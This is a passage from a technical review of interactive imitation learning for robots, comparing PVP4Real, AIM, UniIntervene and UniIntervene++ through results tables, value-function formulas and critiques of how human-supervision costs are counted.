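The researchers trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. In one task, a robot had to travel along a corridor without hitting obstacles or people, using only colour and depth images. In the other, a robot followed a walking person from about four metres away, using the position and size of a box that a separate program drew around the person in the camera image.

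Each training session lasted 2,000 steps and took about seven minutes of supervision. The baseline, behavioural cloning (BC), learned to imitate about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Test | PVP4Real | BC |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: moving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Corridor: fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Corridor: moving person | 90% | 45% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 100% | 60% |
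| Delivery robot: following a left curve | 80% | 60% |
| Delivery robot: sudden stop | 85% | 45% |
| Go2: following a sharp turn | 100% | 0% |
| Go2: sudden stop | 100% | 80% |

The sharp turn is the most striking result because nobody demonstrated it during training. A person who walks off sideways soon leaves the camera's view. This rarely happens while a skilled operator is driving, so BC had little data on how to recover. PVP4Real's robot did lose sight of people during training, and its supervisor showed it what to do.

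Under that explanation, the supervised training contributes more than the value function. HG-DAgger would collect the same kind of recovery data without learning any values, but Peng, Liu and Zhou didn't test it or plain PVP on the robots. Their results show that a reward-free override method can train a real robot quickly, but not how much the critic contributes.

The simulated experiments in MetaDrive include plain PVP, with eight runs per method. A trained policy stood in for the supervisor and succeeded about 80 per cent of the time by itself. PVP4Real completed the task more often than HACO and EIL and needed less intervention. Peng, Liu and Zhou claim only that PVP4Real needed less intervention than PVP, so the imitation term seems to reduce intervention more than it improves the final policy.

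### Using values to decide when to ask for help

All of these methods need someone to watch the agent continuously. A learned value function could reduce that burden by signalling when the agent needs help. The signal would have to compare one state with another, which choosing an action does not require. PVP's values are badly suited to this comparison because a step that leads into a human correction can have a value near +1, while the last step of a perfect drive has a target of 0.

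Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a separate value function for this purpose. Their method, AIM, needs no task reward. It reverses PVP's signs, so a high value means that a person would probably step in:

J_AIM = E[(Q_I(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f(a_r, a_h) · (Q_I(s, a_r) − 1)²].

Here a_r is the action the current policy would take in a state where the person once took control. The filter f is 1 if the squared distance between a_r and a_h exceeds a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise.

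PVP has no such filter, so the labels on near-identical actions can cancel each other. AIM sets ε to the average squared distance between the agent's and the human's actions after an initial supervised period. In the driving log, the squared distances are 1.44 at s2 and 0.0025 at s3, so ε would be 0.72 if these were the only two pairs. AIM would then label the agent's right turn at s2 as needing help, but not its nearly correct action at s3. Because a_r comes from the current policy, AIM would stop applying the label at s2 once the agent had learned to steer left.

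AIM spreads these values with PVP's reward-free TD loss, but the maximum in the TD target now selects the worst next action instead of the best. In the log, a1 leads to s2, where the right turn has a value of about +1. Action a1 therefore gets about +0.99, and the agent should ask for help at s1. PVP can give a1 the same value, but in PVP that value means a1 is a good action.

Training with AIM works as follows:

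1. A person supervises the first two drives in the usual way, and AIM uses the data to fit the value function.
2. The agent then drives alone and calls the person when Q_I(s, a_r) exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the values in the agent buffer.
3. The person drives until the agent's proposals are within ε of the human actions.
4. The policy learns by imitating the human actions. The value function decides only when to call.

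Requests can become rarer as the agent improves because the buffer keeps risky states from early training that a better agent seldom visits, and because takeovers end sooner when the agent agrees with the person. Cai and colleagues attribute the decline to falling values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold is a percentile of the values in the buffer, so it falls with them and about 5 per cent of the buffer always lies above it.

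The experiments used trained neural policies as experts instead of people. Each method had five training runs and a budget of 2,000 steps that the expert had to watch. ThriftyDAgger, included for comparison, requests help when its estimate of the policy's uncertainty is high.

| Method | MetaDrive expert steps / all steps | MetaDrive success | MiniGrid Four Room success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1,900 / 7,700 | 82% | 63% |
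| PVP | 400 / 2,000 | 62% | 34% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 / 2,000 | 61% | 20% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 / 9,500 | 58% | 42% |

All 2,000 of PVP's steps count towards the budget, but AIM's steps count only when the agent requests help. AIM therefore got nearly four times as much driving and nearly five times as many expert actions as PVP. The comparison is fair only if nobody has to watch between requests, and on a public road someone would have to stay alert in case the agent failed to request help.

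The simulated expert also intervenes when its action differs enough from the agent's, the same rule AIM uses to assign its labels. Real supervisors respond to other things, such as several seconds of poor progress, so AIM might predict their interventions less well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human experiments. Two of the three researchers also worked on PVP, so these figures aren't an independent check of PVP.

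An ablation in MetaDrive gives further evidence that spreading the labels matters. Without the TD loss, AIM's success rate fell to 57 per cent. Assigning +1 and −1 as rewards instead of values gave 61 per cent, a much milder failure than in PVP's preliminary experiment. This makes sense because AIM's policy only imitates the expert, so it can't learn to provoke takeovers to collect the rewards.

### Recovery without a person

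*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a value function to call an automatic recovery policy before a person has to step in. Unlike AIM, it needs a task reward and recordings labelled as successes or failures. From these recordings it learns a value V that rises towards 1 as the robot approaches success.

A low value alone doesn't trigger recovery, because a robot may pass through awkward states while grasping or aligning an object. The system instead measures how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate e:

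R_t = (1 − V_t) Σ γ_r^i [e − (V_{t−i} − V_{t−i−1})],

where the sum covers the last few steps and γ_r gives older ones less weight. Suppose V is 0.3, e is 0.02, γ_r is 0.9 and the sum covers five steps. If V hasn't changed, R is about 0.057. If V has risen by 0.02 at each step, R is 0. The factor 1 − V_t makes the trigger less sensitive near the end of a task, so a robot stalled at a V of 0.9 has an R of only 0.008.

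When the predicted risk is high enough, the system searches past interventions for a similar situation and retrieves a better state that the robot later reached. A recovery policy then steers the robot towards that state.

Deng and colleagues combined this system with HIL-SERL and tested it on five tasks with a real robot arm. Average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. Each task had 20 test attempts, so the gain in success could be due to chance. The reduction in human control was larger and appeared in every task.

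The recovery system stays fixed while the robot's policy improves, so it may interrupt a policy that no longer needs help. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning the value of each source of control during training. A scheduler chooses among the current policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a program that combines ready-made movements for the task. Its reward is the task reward minus penalties for using assistance and taking a long time. The system also enforces regular periods without assistance and lengthens them if the policy keeps making progress. Otherwise, the scheduler might keep choosing a reliable source of assistance and never test whether the policy had improved.

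On five tasks, Lin and colleagues report 89.7 per cent success with human control in 0.77 per cent of steps. UniIntervene reached 83.7 per cent success with 18.8 per cent human control. The lower human control figure partly reflects work moved elsewhere, since people still have to supply the demonstrations and set up the movement program.

The share of human control can also vary widely between studies of the same method. On the whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL's share was 30.5 per cent in the UniIntervene paper and 63.1 per cent in its successor, although both used the same model of robot arm and the same kind of input device. UniIntervene's share for that task is 10.9 per cent in both papers, so Lin and colleagues may have reused the earlier result but run HIL-SERL again. If so, part of the difference between the methods could be due to who was supervising, as it might be in the two sets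 of HACO results.
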